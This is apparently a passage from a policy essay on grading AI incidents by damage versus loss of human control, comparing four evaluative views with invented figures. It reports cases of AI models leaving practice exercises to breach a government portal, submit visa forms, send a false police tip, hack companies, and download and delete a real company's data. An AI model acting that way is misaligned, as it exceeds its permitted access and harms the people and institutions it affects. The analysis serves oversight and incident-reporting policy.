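The people who had lost control of the models were at OpenAI and Anthropic, and they weren't the ones who were angry. The officials mostly still controlled their own work, since the State Department decided what to do with the visa forms and the police decided which leads to follow. The Australian government, however, briefly lost control over who could read its non-public files. Its anger may partly reflect that loss, but a human hacker could have caused it too. The official reactions are therefore weak evidence for the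 self-determination view.

### Four rules for grading

Each view implies a different rule for grading how bad an event was:

- On the consequence view, the grade is the damage that followed. Loss of control only raises the estimated likelihood of future damage.
- On the risk-harm view, the grade is the damage plus the rise in expected damage that the event caused, even if the danger came to nothing.
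- On the option-value view, the grade is the damage plus the value of the chance to correct things, for as long as people had lost it.
- On the self-determination view, the grade is the damage plus an amount that depends on which decisions people lost, for how long and without whose consent.

Three of the four grades for the water supply follow from the invented figures used earlier to value the stop command. Suppose that operators with a working stop command would always have caught a failure in time, and that the AI in fact stays good all year.

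The consequence view gives that year a grade of 0. The risk-harm view gives it 5, because the city faced a 10% chance of a result 50 below zero. The option-value view gives it 5.4. The extra 0.4 is the 10% chance that operators would have needed to stop a bad system, multiplied by 4, the value of going back to manual running. The self-determination view adds an amount that can't be calculated from these figures.

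Nobody has published comparable figures for the three real incidents, so their grades in this table are rough judgements.

| Event | Consequence view | Risk-harm view | Option-value view | Self-determination view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | Slight: the cost of investigating and responding | Slight, or more if the model could have reached patients' records | Moderate: the agency could not respond for twelve weeks | Moderate: a government briefly lost its say over who read its files |
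| Visa applications | Almost none | Slight | Slight: officials could discard the forms | Slight: officials still decided every application |
| False tip | Almost none | Slight: detectives might have followed a false lead | Slight: police could discard the tip | Slight: police still ran the investigation |
| Water supply, one good year | 0 | 5 | 5.4 | High: a whole city could not change how its water was run |

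The views differ most on the water supply, which gets the lowest grade in the table on the consequence view and the highest on the self-determination view. The city agreed to install the AI but never agreed to lose the power to stop it, and the residents had even less say. On the consequence view, none of this matters because the residents got clean water.

The grades for the Medicare breach differ for another reason. On the consequence view, the breach was bad mainly because people spent time and money responding to it. If those costs count, a thorough investigation by the government would make the incident worse, while ignoring the email would keep the grade at zero. Leaving the costs out avoids this problem, but then there is nothing to grade unless someone finds that the model read something important.

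The option-value grade is higher because OpenAI notified Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, late. For twelve weeks the agency didn't know about the weakness, so it couldn't fix it or look for similar ones elsewhere. The longer the delay, the more the agency lost, but only if it would have acted on an earlier email.

Under the risk-harm view, the grade for the false tip depends on whose evidence determines the risk. Someone who knew only that a false lead had reached a police website would think that an innocent person might be questioned. Someone who knew exactly how the spam filter worked might put the chance of that near zero. The grade could also depend on when the danger ended. If the filter caught the message within a second, the danger lasted no longer than that, although even Anthropic didn't know about the tip until late September.

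On the self-determination view, the visa applications and the tip get low grades because they added only a few forms to the officials' routine work, and the officials still made all the decisions that were theirs to make. The grade would be higher if 20,000 false tips had kept detectives from finding the real ones, because the police would then have lost some control over their own investigations.

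Apart from the Medicare breach, the real incidents barely distinguish the four views, because people lost so little in them. All four views would rank the breach above the visa forms. The hypothetical water supply case distinguishes the views much better, because people lost control for years but suffered no damage.

### Counting the same damage twice

Anyone who wants to grade loss of control as well as damage has to avoid counting the same damage twice. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a company has a 20% chance of losing control of a system each year. If it does, there is a 5% chance of damage of 1,000. The expected damage is:

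0.2 × 0.05 × 1,000 = 10 a year

A risk manager might then add a separate line for the loss of control itself. To decide how severe it is, the manager asks what it would probably lead to and gets 5% of 1,000, or 50. The register now looks like this:

| Entry | Yearly probability | Severity | Expected severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage after loss of control | 0.01 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Loss of control | 0.2 | 50 | 10 |
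| Total | | | 20 |

The total has doubled, but the company is in no more danger. The 50 in the second line is the same damage as the 1,000 in the first, assessed at an earlier point. A company that used this register would spend too much on preventing loss of control compared with dangers that appear on only one line.

The error can grow as the register gets more detailed. Suppose the company loses control only after an untested update. The probability of such an update is 0.4 a year, and half of these updates lead to loss of control. An untested update then has an expected damage of 25, so a line for updates adds another 10 (0.4 × 25) and brings the total to 30. A more careful analyst who listed six steps would report six times the company's actual expected damage.

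A defender of the risk-harm view could reply that 20 is the right total because exposure to danger is a harm in addition to the damage, so the register should include both. But by the same reasoning the total could be 30, because people exposed to an untested update are also in danger. To defend 20, they would need a principled reason to count exposure at only one of the steps. They could count each person's exposure once, at its highest point during the year, though it isn't obvious why the highest point should matter most.

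The risk-harm and option-value grades also overlap. In the water-supply case they are 5 and 5.4, and 5 of the 5.4 is the same expected damage. Someone who accepted both views and added the grades would get 10.4, counting that damage twice. In this case, a grade that includes the full option value already covers the risk.

### A weight that nobody has measured

A separate amount for lost self-determination doesn't double-count anything, provided that it covers only the loss of a say and not the damage that might follow. Call this amount *s*. The company's yearly total becomes:

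0.2 × (50 + *s*) = 10 + 0.2*s*

If *s* is 5, the total is 11. If *s* is 50, the total is 20, the same as in the faulty register, but here the second 10 measures something other than the damage. If *s* is 5,000, the total is 1,010, and the damage hardly affects it.

No measurement shows which figure is right. People in the quiz experiment gave up between 8% and 15% of their expected earnings to bet on themselves, but they were choosing how to earn a few dollars. Germany's highest civil court suggested about €100 in compensation for lost control over a phone number, which is little guide to the value of control over a water supply. Surveys could ask people directly what *s* should be, but most would find it hard to answer without thinking about the damage they feared, which is already included in the 50.

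The other parts of the grade also require choices. If we multiply the importance of the lost decisions by how long people lose them, losing the ability to choose the colour of a town's park benches for long enough would count for more than losing control of the power grid for an afternoon. There would be no limit to how much a permanent loss could count, unless we cap it or give less weight to later years. If consent reduces the amount to zero, someone has to decide whose consent counts.

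People may not have to agree on *s* to agree on what to do. Suppose a safeguard costs 8 a year and would halve the chance of losing control, from 0.2 to 0.1. It would prevent expected damage of only 5, which isn't enough to justify buying it. If the loss of self-determination also counts, the safeguard would prevent expected harm of 0.1 × (50 + *s*), which is more than 8 whenever *s* is above 30. People who put *s* at 40 and people who put it at 4,000 can therefore agree to buy the safeguard. Anyone who holds the consequence view would still disagree with them, because on that view *s* is zero.

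### Warnings, false alarms and silence

Graded only by damage, the visa applications score about the same as a day when nothing happened, even though they showed that a model would leave a practice exercise and use a live government system.

Damage also depends partly on luck. In one of Anthropic's earlier incidents, an internal research model broke into real accounts during a hacking exercise and stopped when it realised they were real. Anthropic then reran the model from earlier points in the record, and in most of the reruns it kept attacking. The company concluded that the good outcome may have been luck. Grading by damage would give the company credit for that luck, although the model might not stop next time.

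Defenders of the consequence view can reasonably answer that they would grade the incident at zero but raise their estimate of how likely future damage is. Their rule already treats loss of control as a matter of likelihood. The practical difficulty is that the estimate has to be recorded where people will see it. If a company publishes only severity grades, or a ministry reads only the incidents graded above a certain level, the change in likelihood may go unnoticed.

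One problem with grading events that did no damage is the number of false alarms. Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' activity for more incidents like its earlier ones. The first pass flagged 9.2 million for closer review because they showed signs of internet access. The review found the same four incidents and no others as severe. A regulator who asked for reports of every odd action that hurt nobody could receive far more than anyone could read, and might miss the few that mattered.

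The other problem is that companies may conceal incidents. People often discover damage because somebody falls ill or notices that money is missing, but a harmless loss of control may leave no victim to complain. In all three incidents, the authorities learned what had happened from the company whose model had done it. If a high grade brings fines or bad publicity, the company has a reason not to report incidents, or not to look for them.

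Google gave less cause for confidence. Fischer and Presta report that Google's Gemini model hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test. They say the company waited nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when a newspaper asked.

Hoefer describes a similar conflict over how much detail a report should contain. An account of exactly what failed, and when engineers knew about it, would help other companies prevent the next incident, but it would also help anyone who wanted to sue. A regulator could reduce the conflict by separating the grade from the penalty. It could fine companies for damage and for late reports, but not for a high loss-of-control grade on an incident they reported promptly. Companies might still hide incidents to protect their reputations, but they would have less to lose by reporting them.

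A deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident can also cause problems. It would have ignored the roughly two months OpenAI took to discover the Medicare breach. It could also favour companies with poor monitoring, because a company can't miss the deadline for an incident it never notices. Recording when each incident began, as well as when the company found it, would show how long detection took.

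### One score or two

An incident report could score damage and loss of control separately instead of combining them in one grade. Seismologists do something similar. An earthquake's magnitude measures its size at the source, while its intensity describes the shaking and its effects at a particular place. An earthquake under an empty desert can have a high magnitude and do no damage, without any conflict between the two measures.

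Anthropic partly followed this approach when it assessed its earlier incidents. It rated how worrying three models' behaviour was, from green to red, separately from the damage they had done. Claude Opus 4.7 had downloaded a real company's user data in bulk and deleted records, but its ratings were only green and yellow. It had mistaken the company for the fictional target of its exercise because the names were similar. Claude Mythos 5 got two reds and an orange, largely because it had dismissed strong evidence that it was on the real internet.

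Nuclear regulators rate incidents on the seven-level International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale. They separately rate the effects on people and the environment, the state of the barriers that contain radiation, and how far the plant's layers of protection failed. The final rating is the highest of the three rather than their sum, so the same danger can't count twice. A 1989 fire at the Vandellòs plant in Spain released no radioactivity but badly damaged the plant's safety systems, and it is rated level 3.

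Level 3 is also the highest rating the nuclear scale gives for failed protection alone. That limit makes sense on the consequence view, since a plant losing its protection without anyone being hurt is less bad than Chernobyl, which rates level 7. On the self-determination view, a similar limit for AI would be a mistake, because a country that had permanently lost control of its government to an AI could never score above level 3 as long as the AI ruled it well.

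With two scores, people who disagree about the value of control can use the same report. Those who hold the consequence view can treat the control score as evidence about future damage, while those who hold the self-determination view can treat it as part of how bad the event was. For this to work, the control score should record facts, such as which limits the model crossed, how long people took to notice, whether they could stop it and whose decisions it affected. If it includes an estimate of the damage that might follow, the two scores overlap and anyone who adds them will double-count that damage.

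Scoring damage and control separately still leaves some comparisons hard. The Medicare breach is worse than the visa applications on both, so ranking them requires no weights. But a regulator with one team of investigators may have to choose between a model that caused $10 million of damage before engineers easily shut it down and one that did no damage but ignored every command for a month. Either choice implicitly weighs control against damage. With separate scores, other people can at least see that choice and argue with it.
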